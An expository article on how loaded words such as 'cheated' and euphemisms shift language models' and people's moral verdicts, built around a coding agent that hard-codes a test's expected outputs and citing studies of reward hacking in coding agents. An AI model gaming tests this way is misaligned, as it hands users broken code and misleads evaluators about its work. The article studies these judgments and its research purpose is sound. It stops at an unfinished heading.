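# How framing and loaded wording change language models' moral verdicts

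## Acts, descriptions and verdicts

People increasingly use large language models to judge conduct. A user might ask whether a lie was excusable, or a company might ask whether an AI system broke its instructions. The model works from a written description, so its answer may depend on the wording as well as on what was done. As *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) notes, human moral judgments also shift with wording and with the order in which scenarios appear, and researchers have not settled whether models shift more than people do.

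Coding agents are language models that write, run and edit programs with little human help. Suppose, for example, that a user asks one for a function that decides whether a number is prime, and supplies a test that runs the function on five numbers and compares its outputs with the correct answers. The agent reads the test file, then writes a function that returns the expected output for each of those five numbers and "not prime" for everything else. The function passes the test but gives the wrong answer for every prime that isn't in it.

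Someone who wanted a second model's opinion of this could put it in several ways:

- The agent cheated on the test.
- The agent worked around the test.
- The agent read the test file and wrote the five expected outputs into its function, and the test passed.

"Cheated" condemns the act, while "worked around" comes close to excusing it by treating the test as an obstacle. A plain description lets readers judge for themselves, but it also omits details, such as what the user wanted. A user who had asked for a temporary stand-in to try out the rest of a program would have no complaint.

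Programmers use the terms "hard-coding" and "special-casing" for writing code to produce the specific answers a test expects, and researchers describe the practice with varying degrees of disapproval. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) list special-casing among four kinds of "cheating". The word was justified because they altered tests to contradict the written specification and told the agents to follow the specification, so an agent could pass only by breaking an instruction. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies much the same behaviour as "visible-test overfitting", a term that could also describe a statistical accident. *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing coding benchmarks, describes only what an auditor can see, which is constants in the program that match values in the tests. It adds that some matches (a zero, an empty string, a standard error message)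 are usually harmless. The behaviour remains a concern, and *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a recent coding benchmark, grades some tasks partly on modified versions of public tests so that an agent cannot pass by storing the published answers.

### What the judging model has to go on

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) point out in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that language models judge a dilemma as presented and cannot look for missing context. A model that reads "the agent cheated on the test" cannot open the test file or ask the user. It has only that sentence, in which the word "cheated" already contains a judgment.

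A judge that receives the agent's whole log is better placed, but the prompt around the log is also a description. The evaluation group METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to search for reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the intended task. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the prompt told the model to look for "cheating" and for "hacky" ways to a high score. Zhong and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 that every log it read was a successful cheating attempt, so that it would sort the logs by method and not argue about whether they were legitimate. Both prompts suited their purpose (METR's staff checked the flagged runs by hand), but a condemnation under either prompt would be little evidence of how a model would judge the same log without the word "cheating" in the prompt. In many runs of one task, the agent wrote code to read an answer file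 that did not exist, and METR counted this as reward hacking while conceding that it might not really be "cheating".

Such verdicts have consequences. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users sought advice on what to do in their own lives in roughly 6% of a random sample of conversations from March and April 2026. Claude sometimes agreed that an absent partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Models also grade other models' output, as when a separate instance of Claude graded the relationship advice that Anthropic used to train recent versions of Claude. Researchers also question models about actions like the models' own, sometimes to argue that a model knew it was doing wrong.

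### Terms

The *act* is what someone did, including the rules, intentions and consequences that bear on whether it was wrong. The *description* is the wording used to present the act to whoever judges it. The *verdict* is the model's answer on whether the act is acceptable or wrong. In the prime-number case, the act includes the user's instructions, even when a description omits them. Two descriptions can therefore differ in how much of the act they convey as well as in how favourable their wording is.

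A *loaded word*, such as "cheat" or "deceive", both describes something and conveys approval or disapproval of it. Philosophers call such words "thick terms". A *euphemism* is a milder substitute for a more direct expression, as "worked around" often is. A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by presenting the same relevant facts differently.

Researchers usually look for framing effects with a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ in one controlled respect. Making a good pair takes care. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of short phrases that differed by one to three tokens (words or pieces of words). One pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Five annotators, who did not know what the study expected, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators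 picked the intended version as the better one, at least four recognised the intended kind of standard (moral, some other norm, or none), and the ratings of how moral the difference seemed met further limits.

Comforting and mocking are different acts, so a verdict should change between them. A pair of descriptions meant to test the effect of a loaded word must differ in that word but describe the same act.

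### Three ways to read a verdict

Most studies use a forced choice. In *Do large language models rank moral values*, the researchers show the model two situations, ask which is morally worse, and require a number as the reply, so that the verdict fits in one token. They ask every question in both orders. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, offer the model two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule. They ask each question in three forms and two orders, with ten runs of each combination, which gives sixty answers. They estimate how likely the model is to choose to break the rule from the share of answers that favour doing so.

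Forced choices are easy to count but don't record how severe a verdict is. Two models may both answer "wrong" about hard-coding even if one would rate it mildly regrettable and the other outrageous.

Ratings recover the degree. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asks how morally acceptable a course of action is, from 0 for totally unacceptable to 10 for totally acceptable, and puts the same question about the alternative course. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, Huang takes the difference:

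stance = acceptability of the act − acceptability of the alternative

Suppose a model rates hard-coding the five outputs at 2 out of 10 and reporting that the function does not work at 7. Its stance is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Subtracting one rating from the other helps correct for a model that gives everything low marks. Huang averages over 24 versions of the rating question, which vary the scale, its direction, the wording and the course of action being judged.

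The remaining method measures the probability of the answer token. A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and researchers can read these numbers if they have access to them. Liga and colleagues give a model the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and compare the probabilities of "justified" and "wrong". This detects shifts that a forced choice would hide. For example, a softer verb might lower the probability of "wrong" from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the model's most likely answer. The method is harder to use in practice because many commercial models do not expose the full probabilities, the result depends on which words the researcher counts as answers, and a model that reasons first has no answer token to read until it has finished.

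Huang also used a less common format, in which models stated a decision in free text and other models transcribed it. According to both model families used for transcription, 97.5% of the 23,035 free-text responses committed to one course of action.

### Why one answer is weak evidence

Models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault, and ran each one three times on four models. GPT-4.1 returned the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%. Across the four models, verdicts from the same model on unedited text differed at an average rate of 8.3%. When the researchers made trivial edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant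 sentence, 7.5% of verdicts flipped, which randomness alone could account for.

Running the same prompt a hundred times gives a precise estimate of how a model answers that prompt, but it doesn't show how the answer would change if the question were put differently. When Huang compared ratings across logically equivalent versions of a question, chance variation between repeats accounted for only 9.8% of the spread in the median model configuration. The form of the question accounted for the rest. Whether the question used "acceptable", "right" or "should" affected the ratings far more than whether the scale ran to 10 or to 100.

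Other parts of the prompt also affect verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, asking for the explanation before the verdict, instead of after it as in the standard prompt, changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited dilemmas. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers changed when the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" were relabelled "(A)" and "(B)". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts flipped most in close cases, where a model's verdict already varied between runs. Rewording probably wouldn't change a verdict on a massacre, but a single verb could more plausibly change a verdict on hard-coded outputs where nobody has said what the user asked for.

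*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training text. Loaded words make it harder to tell. People who write that someone "cheated" usually disapprove of that person, so a model could learn to answer "wrong" to the word almost regardless of what the agent typed.

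### What can vary between two prompts

When two prompts about the same agent produce different verdicts, the difference may lie in any of four places.

| What varies | Example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| The words for the act | "Cheated on the test" becomes "worked around the test" | No, if both convey the same facts |
| The emotional or narrative setting | The user tells the story in the first person, with a paragraph about a miserable week | No, unless the setting adds a relevant fact |
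| The form of the question | "Is this acceptable?" becomes "Is this wrong?", or the options swap places | No, though "yes" may have to become "no" |
| The facts | The user had asked for a stand-in that returns those five values | Yes |

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) clearly state the principle behind the last column in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. If two prompts preserve the same morally relevant structure, a morally sensitive model should find substantially the same morally relevant features in both. They tested eight models on 1,000 short cases, adding emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat history. The number of features the models listed often changed, but the content of the lists stayed stable. This result is more encouraging than most of the literature, but the study measured the lists of features, not the verdicts. A model could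 list the same features both times and still reach different verdicts.

A test has to change the facts as well as the wording and compare how far each change moves the verdict, because stability alone is not enough. A model that answered "wrong" to everything would be perfectly stable, but it would also condemn the agent whose user had asked for a stand-in.

It can be hard to sort an edit into one of the four rows. Sauter and Schirmer make some of their cases more emotional by adding details such as "terrified screams", without changing the available actions or the core outcomes. They make others more personal by turning anonymous hostages into "your family". Many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers, so this edit arguably changes a fact that matters, and a model that changes its verdict in response isn't necessarily making a mistake. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva make a similar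 distinction. Retelling a quarrel in the third person preserves the dilemma, but adding "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" gives the judge new evidence about the narrator.

Wording raises the same difficulty. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes a question for models about a line of code that ends the test process before any check has run. One answer option describes the line as a reward hack, the other as a legitimate technique that lets the tests run correctly. The second description is kinder, but it is also false, since the tests never run. A model may therefore reject it because it understands the code, rather than because of the description's tone. "Cheated" and "worked around" may also differ in the facts they convey. A judge can learn from "cheated" that a rule was in force and that the agent broke it, which is a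 reason to be harsher.

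## When a loaded word states a fact and when it only evaluates

Suppose a model answers "wrong" when it reads that the agent cheated on the test, and "acceptable" when it reads that the agent worked around the test. It is tempting to conclude that the model is biased by the word "cheated". Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The two descriptions concern the same act.
2. Neither description states a relevant fact that the other omits.
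3. The verdicts differ.
4. So the wording made the difference.

Repeated runs can easily show whether two wordings get different verdicts. It is harder to establish that the wordings describe the same act and state the same facts, and "cheated" and "worked around" probably don't state the same facts. Even when wording does change the verdict, the model isn't necessarily biased, because it may not have made a mistake.

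### Whether the descriptions concern the same act

In rational choice theory, *description invariance* is the principle that a rational person evaluates a thing the same way however it is described. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, argues that the principle needs exceptions for people who don't know everything. Fisher imagines a student who admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline, thinks less of some legal defences by Tully, and doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man. The student rates Cicero above Tully, which is ignorant but not incoherent, because as far as the student knows there were two orators and one was better.

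Not knowing that two descriptions refer to the same thing doesn't always justify evaluating it differently under each. In another of Fisher's examples, a shopper has just tried on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. If the shopper would rate the fit higher on hearing the shop assistant call it "the Givenchy one", that is snobbery, because the brand adds nothing to what the shopper learned by wearing the dress. Fisher considers different evaluations reasonable when the judge doesn't know that the descriptions refer to the same thing, believes that they could refer to things with different properties, and would be justified in evaluating things with those properties differently. Fisher adds a parallel exception for differences in the surrounding context.

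A language model is usually in the student's position. Researchers normally put each description in a separate conversation, so a model given "worked around the test" has no information that the same log was also described as "cheated on the test". Based on its input, the two phrases could describe different actions by different agents.

Asking a model whether two sentences describe the same act may not reveal how it interprets each one alone. Fisher raises this problem for a similar test that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed for people. Under their test, two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person would, on reflection, regard them as descriptions of the same problem. But someone who hears that a basketball player made 40% of his shots may take it to mean at least 40%, and "missed 60%" to mean at least 60%, in which case the first player could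 well be better. Seeing both figures together might prompt people to read them as exact, but that wouldn't show that they had read either one that way on its own. Fisher admits that this is speculative.

It is safer for both descriptions to state what the agent did in the same words, so that the act is clearly the same.

### What "cheated" adds to the facts

"Cheat" usually implies that someone broke a rule and meant to. A student who takes notes into an exam because they honestly believe the rules allow them has made a mistake, but most people wouldn't call it cheating. The word can also suggest that the person passed off the result as genuine. "Worked around" implies none of this. Programmers often work around faulty software, usually with their employers' approval.

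Replacing "cheated" with "worked around" may remove not only the disapproval but also the information that someone intentionally broke a rule and concealed something. A model may become more lenient after the swap because the description gives it less to condemn. If the rest of the prompt already states those facts, the swap removes much less information.

The classic framing experiments used descriptions that were *logically equivalent*, meaning that if either is true, the other must be. An example is "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die". "Cheated" and "worked around" are not logically equivalent, since an agent can work around something without breaking any rule. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that even logical equivalence is too weak a standard. They proposed *information equivalence*, which holds when a listener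 can draw no relevant inference from the speaker's choice of one description over the other.

### Wording as testimony

Speakers rarely choose their words at random, so their wording is evidence about what they know and think. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that demonstrate this. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either remarkably impressive or unimpressive, then described its record to a manager. Those who read about the impressive team were more likely to report its number of successes rather than its number of failures. A manager who hears about successes can therefore reasonably infer that the speaker thinks well of the team.

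"Cheated" is testimony in the same way, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a judge sees many reports of agents that wrote expected outputs into a function, and that the user had forbidden this in half of them. Suppose also that writers use the word "cheated" in 60% of the forbidden cases and 10% of the permitted ones. When the judge reads "cheated" and knows nothing else about the rules, the probability that the user had forbidden it is

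(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

When the report doesn't contain the word, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.31 that the user had forbidden hard-coding. If tone had no effect on the judge, it might answer "wrong" with probability 0.64 given that the user had forbidden hard-coding, and 0.12 given that the user had permitted it. Weighting these by how likely each case is gives a probability of "wrong" of about 0.57 after "cheated" and 0.28 without it. All of that 0.29 difference comes from a sensible inference about a rule that nobody stated.

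Many people endorse such inferences when asked. McKenzie and colleagues described a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Slightly more than half of respondents said the patient would do well to let the doctor's wording affect the decision. Giving them an argument that the two descriptions contain the same information made no significant difference.

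How much weight a word deserves also depends on who chose it. In six experiments with 1,211 people, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025, *From preference shifts to information leaks*) found that framing effects consistently shrank when the speaker's interests competed with the listener's, but only occasionally when the researchers limited the speaker's freedom to choose a frame. By the same logic, a judge should give less weight to "cheated" from a rival of the company that built the agent than from an independent auditor. A bare prompt contains no information about who wrote the description or what they wanted.

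When researchers assign wording at random, they break the link between the word and the facts. A model that has not been told this may still take "cheated" as evidence about what happened, as it would in an ordinary report. That inference would be false in the experiment, though reasonable nearly everywhere else.

### Whether description and evaluation come apart

So far we have assumed that a researcher can restate the facts that "cheated" conveys in neutral words. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible for thick terms in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts them with "thin" terms such as "wrong" and "good", which evaluate an act with little or no description of it. "Selfish" is thick because a bad act is selfish only if the agent put their own interests ahead of other people's to some significant degree.

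*Separabilists* hold that a thick term's description and evaluation are distinct parts that one could in principle separate, while *inseparabilists* hold that the two are irreducibly fused. The best-known argument for inseparability draws on the philosopher John McDowell. If "courageous" were just a neutral description with praise added, an outsider could learn the description and predict which new acts a community would call courageous, without trying to understand why the community admires them. McDowell thought that nobody could do this, because people's values guide how they apply the word to new cases.

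Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that the outsider would fail but deny that this makes the parts inseparable. In their view, the descriptive part of a thick term may specify only the general type of fact that matters, with evaluation determining which facts of that type count. On one of their analyses, calling an act selfish means roughly that it is wrong because of some unspecified property it has through bringing about the agent's happiness rather than other people's. People who share this concept can still disagree about cases. A strict impartialist will call it selfish to choose 10 units of happiness for oneself over 11 for someone else. A person who thinks we may favour ourselves somewhat will disagree, but may still call it selfish to choose 10 over 1,000.

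"Cheat" plausibly works in a similar way. It implies that something about how the agent broke or evaded the rules made the act wrong, without specifying which rule or what made the breach serious. Two engineers could agree on everything in a log and still disagree about whether the agent cheated, because one objects to any broken instruction and the other only to breaches that mislead the user. A judge who reads only "cheated" can tell that the wrong involved breaking or evading a rule, but has to guess which rule and why the breach was serious.

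If McDowell is right, there may be no neutral phrase that covers all and only the acts that people call cheating. But an experiment needs only a neutral account of what one agent did on one occasion, which the log provides. The dispute matters more when a researcher wants to generalise. If hard-coding test outputs, marking cards and hiring someone to write an essay have only the evaluation in common, an effect of the word "cheat" in one of these cases may not carry over to the others.

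Philosophers also dispute whether evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning or only accompanies its use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it sounds odd to say that making fun of an insecure person is cruel but not bad in any way. Those who think evaluation is part of the meaning can explain this simply by saying that the sentence contradicts itself. Others think "cruel" conveys disapproval through what speakers normally take for granted. Some of them conclude that there are loaded words but no thick concepts.

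Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, analysed answers from 779 English speakers to test whether people can use a loaded word without its praise or criticism. Participants read statements in which a speaker called someone's behaviour rude, for example, but added that she wasn't saying anything negative about it. They rated from 1 to 9 whether the speaker had contradicted herself. Negative terms for behaviour averaged 7.29, almost the same as denying something that a word strictly entails, such as that a couch is a piece of furniture (7.33). Denying what a remark merely suggests, such as that someone who ate "some" of the cookies didn't eat them all, averaged 3.04. Positive terms such as "friendly" were easier to separate from praise, with an average of 5.98.

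Willemsen and Reuter think their results support the view that evaluation is part of the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, because speakers may be able to suspend the evaluation less directly, for instance by saying that someone can be truthfully and neutrally described as chaste, whether or not that is a good thing. The experiment was also limited to twelve adjectives, so it didn't test verbs such as "cheated". Still, it suggests that adding that no criticism is intended wouldn't make "cheated" neutral, since many readers would find this contradictory.

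### Crossing the words with the facts

The remedy is to state every relevant fact in every description and vary the wording and the facts independently. Two wordings and two sets of facts give four descriptions.

In the coding example, all four versions would begin with the user asking for a function that identifies prime numbers and supplying a test with five primes. The facts differ in the next sentence. In two versions the user tells the agent not to write the expected outputs into the function, and in the other two the user says that it may do so for now. The agent then reads the instruction and the test file. In one wording, it "cheated on the test by writing the five expected outputs into the function". In the other, it "wrote the five expected outputs into the function". Every version ends with the test passing and the agent telling the user exactly what it did, so the judge doesn't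 have to guess whether the agent hid anything.

These are invented probabilities that a model answers "wrong":

| | "Cheated" | Neutral wording | Difference made by the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| User forbade it | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| User permitted it | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Difference made by the facts | 0.44 | 0.52 | |

The *word effect* is the average change when the wording changes and the stated facts do not. The *act effect* is the average change when the facts change and the wording does not:

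word effect = [(0.92 − 0.64) + (0.48 − 0.12)] / 2 = 0.32

act effect = [(0.92 − 0.48) + (0.64 − 0.12)] / 2 = 0.48

The *interaction* measures whether the word matters more under one set of facts than under the other:

interaction = (0.92 − 0.64) − (0.48 − 0.12) = −0.08

The negative sign means that "cheated" raises the probability less when the user had forbidden hard-coding. This may be because the probability is already 0.64 in the neutral version, which leaves less room for an increase.

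The word effect and the act effect add up to 0.80, which is also the distance from the mildest cell (0.12) to the harshest (0.92). Dividing the word effect by this total gives the *word share*:

word share = 0.32 / 0.80 = 40%

The two effects always add up in this way because the formula averages over two routes between the same cells. If a researcher starts from the permitted case in neutral wording and adds "cheated" first, the probability rises by 0.36, and changing the facts then raises it by another 0.44. The word accounts for 45% of the total increase. If the researcher changes the facts first, the probability rises by 0.52, and the word then adds 0.28, or 35% of the total. The word share of 40% is the midpoint of these two shares.

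A researcher couldn't make any of these calculations using only the two bare sentences from the start of this section. If the model took "cheated" to mean that the user had forbidden hard-coding and "worked around" to mean that the user had allowed it, the difference between its verdicts would combine the effects of the word and of the facts it had inferred.

### The cell where "cheated" does not fit

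The weakest of the four cells is the one where the user permitted hard-coding but the description still contains "cheated", which is close to a contradiction. An agent that did what the user allowed doesn't seem to have broken a rule, so the stated facts conflict with the descriptive part of the word. By contrast, "cruel and not bad in any way" is odd because the speaker withdraws the evaluation.

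A judge could resolve the conflict by dismissing the word as a mistake and relying on the stated permission. It could also read "cheated" loosely, as people do when they say they cheated by using ready-made pastry. Or it could take the word literally and infer a violation that the description leaves out, such as a breach of a company policy that the user had no authority to waive. In the last case, some of the 0.36 attributed to the word would be the effect of a fact the judge had assumed.

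*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives a reason to expect that a model won't mention the conflict. The paper uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one without the discussion that people would normally have about it. Its main examples are terms such as "hate speech" and "qualified". The argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish which reading of "cheated" a model would adopt, but a one-word verdict would hide the choice either way.

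Researchers can reduce the problem by stating in every version that the description is complete and that no other rule applied. They can also tell the model that the wording was picked at random, although Ghasemi and colleagues found that limiting a speaker's choice of words had an unreliable effect on people. After the verdict, they can ask the model whether the agent broke any rule. If it answers "yes" more often in the permitted case when the description contains "cheated", the word has changed how the model interprets the facts.

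Changing the facts before the wording avoids the weak cell, going from 0.12 to 0.64 to 0.92. In that order, "cheated" adds 0.28, or 35% of the total increase, in a case where the agent knowingly broke an explicit instruction and the word more or less fits. This figure is more defensible, but it covers only the forbidden case, so it can't show whether the word would make a model condemn an innocent agent.

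If the 0.28 holds up and the model isn't inferring extra facts, then the wording made a difference, but that doesn't prove that either verdict was mistaken. McKenzie and colleagues point out that people's values are often imprecise. Someone who values a hat at between $10 and $20, with no exact price in mind, could reasonably buy it for $15 on one occasion and refuse on another. Similarly, if nothing settles whether it is wrong to break a minor instruction and admit it immediately, a judge might answer "wrong" after one wording and "acceptable" after another without making an error either time. This is still a problem for a researcher who wants to treat the verdict as evidence about the act, because the verdict depends partly on the wording.

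### What the 40% depends on

The word share depends on how far apart the two acts are, so it isn't a fixed property of a model. Suppose the user in the forbidden case had also explained that a bank would rely on the function that afternoon, making the case more serious. If the probabilities in that row rose to 0.98 with "cheated" and 0.90 without it, the word effect would fall to 0.22 and the act effect would rise to 0.64. The word share would drop from 40% to about 26%, even though the model would treat the original cases as before.

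The result also depends on which wordings are compared. Comparing "cheated" with a plain description measures the effect of one loaded word, while comparing it with "worked around" measures the difference between a word that condemns and one that excuses, which will probably be larger. The two wordings can also differ in the detail they give, which complicates some experiments on euphemisms with human participants.

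The choice of scale can change the result for the same acts and words. Statisticians often convert a probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because a rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is in some ways a bigger step than a rise from 0.50 to 0.58. In log-odds, the word share in the original example is about 43%. "Cheated" adds 1.87 in the forbidden case and 1.91 in the permitted one, so the interaction almost disappears. The word seemed to matter less when the user had forbidden hard-coding mostly because its effect was measured in probabilities.

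If a forced choice records only the more probable answer, the word share falls to zero for the same model and the same four descriptions. The model answers "wrong" in both forbidden cases, where the probability of "wrong" is 0.92 and 0.64, and "acceptable" in both permitted cases, where it is 0.48 and 0.12. A slightly more lenient instruction from the user could push 0.48 below 0.40 without changing any recorded answer, while a slightly stricter one could push it above 0.50 and make the word appear to matter a great deal. If researchers publish all four probabilities as well as the share, readers can see how close the verdicts were to changing.

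## What loaded words and euphemisms do to human judgment

People also judge an act more leniently when a milder word describes it. Experiments with people suggest how much wording affects judges who clearly have moral concepts, and what reduces that effect.

### Milder words, milder verdicts

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) gave 1,906 US residents short statements about what someone had done and varied one term. One statement used either "torture" or "enhanced interrogation", and another said that a woman worked at either a "slaughterhouse" or a "meat processing plant". Participants evaluated the actions more favourably when the term was more agreeable. In a separate study by Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski, people were less supportive of practices for extracting information from terrorist suspects when those practices were called "torture" (Ohio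 University, 2019).

Participants in experiments by Walker and colleagues judged both kinds of wording largely truthful, and considered speakers who used them more moral and trustworthy than liars. A speaker can therefore influence a verdict through word choice with much less risk to their reputation than by lying.

Euphemisms have similar effects on judgments of crimes. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports studies of bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants in total. People who read a euphemism considered the offence less severe than people who read the plain term, and so were less inclined to want the offender punished.

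Distrust of the speaker doesn't necessarily remove the effect. *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'* describes an experiment on six ethical and unethical business practices. Euphemisms made the unethical practices seem significantly less unethical, even to respondents who thought that companies were hypocritical. This is somewhat at odds with Ghasemi and colleagues' finding that framing effects shrink when the speaker's interests compete with the listener's, though thinking that companies are hypocritical differs from having a conflict of interest with one speaker.

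### What remains when people know the facts

"Enhanced interrogation" could mean anything from long questioning to near-drowning, so a reader who knows nothing else has to guess. Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, describes the last of Walker's four studies, in which some participants saw only the statement while others also received facts about the events. The facts reduced the influence of the wording but did not eliminate it. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, draws the same conclusion from eight experiments with 4,828 participants.

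The reduction suggests that part of the original effect came from participants guessing at details the story left out. The rest may be due to tone, but it could also include guesses about anything the longer description still omitted.

The bribery and fraud studies instead told participants what the euphemisms meant in plain terms. This too reduced the effects on severity and punishment but did not eliminate them. Missing facts are a harder explanation to support for the remaining effect, because a person who knows that a "facilitation payment" was a bribe has learned what the euphemism hid. They might still take the mild label as a sign that the bribe was small or customary. If they don't, they have failed to fully correct their initial judgment.

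A small recent experiment lets us compare the effect of the wording with that of the act. In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026) asked 38 people to each rate all three versions of 40 short stories, from 0 (no violation of norms) to 5 (a severe violation). The average rating was 4.09 when a direct term described the violation, 3.61 when a euphemism did, and 0.74 when the person in the story did nothing wrong.

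Replacing the direct term with the euphemism lowered the rating by 0.48, and then removing the violation lowered it by another 2.87. Measured in this order, the change of word accounts for 0.48 / 3.35, or about 14%, of the difference between the harshest and mildest versions. The coding example averaged over both orders, but that isn't possible here because the experiment had no version that described innocent conduct with a condemning word.

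Even the 14% may not be due to wording alone. In one story, a doctor asks a blood donor about his HIV status, and the donor either lies about it or "conceals" it. These are arguably different acts, because a donor can conceal his status by refusing to answer, without saying anything false. The researchers had checked that people agreed on which term in each pair was softer, but not that both terms described the same facts. After they adjusted for the words' length, frequency and emotional qualities, the difference between direct terms and euphemisms was still about 0.43, and differences in meaning could contribute to it.

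Gorodnicheva and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking and how strongly euphemisms affected their judgments (*r* = 0.05). With only 38 participants, though, they could easily have missed a modest correlation.

### Who responds to a label

The average effect of a word can hide large differences between people. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 2,941 participants, who read invented news reports that called one party, the other, or neither a "victim". In one report, it was undisputed that a police officer had shot an unarmed civilian. Support for the civilian averaged 3.78 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the report called him the victim, and 3.24 when it called the officer the victim.

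The researchers then asked participants which part of the report had influenced them most. About 30% of those who had seen a victim label mentioned the label. Among them, support for the civilian was 4.27 under one label and 2.99 under the other. Among everyone else, it was 3.57 and 3.35, and that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Flusberg and colleagues conclude that many people treat the label as relevant information, while others either don't draw that inference or give more weight to the rest of the report. Participants who named the label evidently knew they had relied on it, which fits this conclusion better than the idea that loaded words work only when people don't notice them. But participants chose what to mention after giving their ratings, so some may have cited the label to justify a view they already held.

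Labels can also backfire. In an earlier study that the paper reviews, some participants read a report that presented the judge Brett Kavanaugh as a victim of false allegations. Those who didn't cite this language, and who were more liberal than most of the others, supported him less than comparable readers of a report without that language.

### One changed word in a money-sharing game

In the *dictator game*, one player (the dictator) decides how to divide some money with another player, who has no say. In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) used a version in which the dictator either kept 50 cents or let the other player have all of it. With only two options, the instructions could differ between groups by a single word. One group chose between "steal from the other participant" and "don't steal from the other participant", and another chose between "boost" and "don't boost".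 Four other groups saw "take", "demand", "give" or "donate".

All 567 participants had correctly answered questions about which choice would earn each player the most, so the dictators knew the monetary consequences of both options, whichever word they saw.

| Name of the selfish option | Dictators who let the other player have the money |
|---|---|
| Steal | 29.5% |
| Take | about 15% |
| Demand | about 15% |
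| Don't donate | about 12% |
| Don't give | about 9% |
| Don't boost | 5.0% |

Capraro and Vanzo state the highest and lowest figures, and the other four are calculated from their regression coefficients. "Steal" produced significantly more generosity than every other word. Most of the other differences were not statistically significant, including the one between "give" and "take", on which earlier experiments had disagreed. The evidence that wording affects generosity is therefore much stronger for an obviously loaded word than for subtle differences in tone.

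People cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's payoff depends on what both do, when experimenters call it the "Community Game" rather than the "Wall Street Game". This may be only because the name changes what players expect of each other. That explanation can't account for wording effects in the dictator game, because a dictator has no need to predict anyone's behaviour.

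To find out whether moral judgment explained the pattern, Capraro and Vanzo asked 221 new participants to rate each option from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". They rescaled the answers to run from −1 to 1 and calculated a difference for each word:

polarisation = rating of the generous option − rating of the selfish option

If people rated stealing at −0.9 and not stealing at 0.6, for example, the polarisation of "steal" would be 1.5. In the first experiment, dictators were more generous when the wording had higher polarisation. The fitted coefficient was 2.218 in log-odds, so a rise of 0.5 in polarisation roughly tripled the odds that a dictator would give the money away. That would raise a 5% chance of giving to about 14%.

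This second experiment is in some ways more relevant to moral verdicts than the first, because participants judged the options rather than choosing between them. Each person saw all six versions of the game, and the ratings differed by word even though the payoffs were the same. When asked whether it was wrong "to steal", some may have thought of theft in general.

It is less certain that the ratings explain the dictators' behaviour. The comparison covers only six words, and any other property that ranks them in a similar order would predict behaviour about as well. One candidate is how strongly each word implies that the money already belonged to the other player. "Steal" suggests that it did, while the instructions said only that 50 cents were available. Capraro and Vanzo raise the possibility that the words changed who the dictators thought possessed the money. If so, the dictators were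 responding partly to a fact they had inferred from the word, as a model might infer from "cheated" that someone broke a rule.

*Playing with words* (Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales, 2021) cites work by Mieth and colleagues in which the rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma changed when the options had morally loaded names such as "I cooperate" and "I cheat".

### Choosing words to one's own advantage

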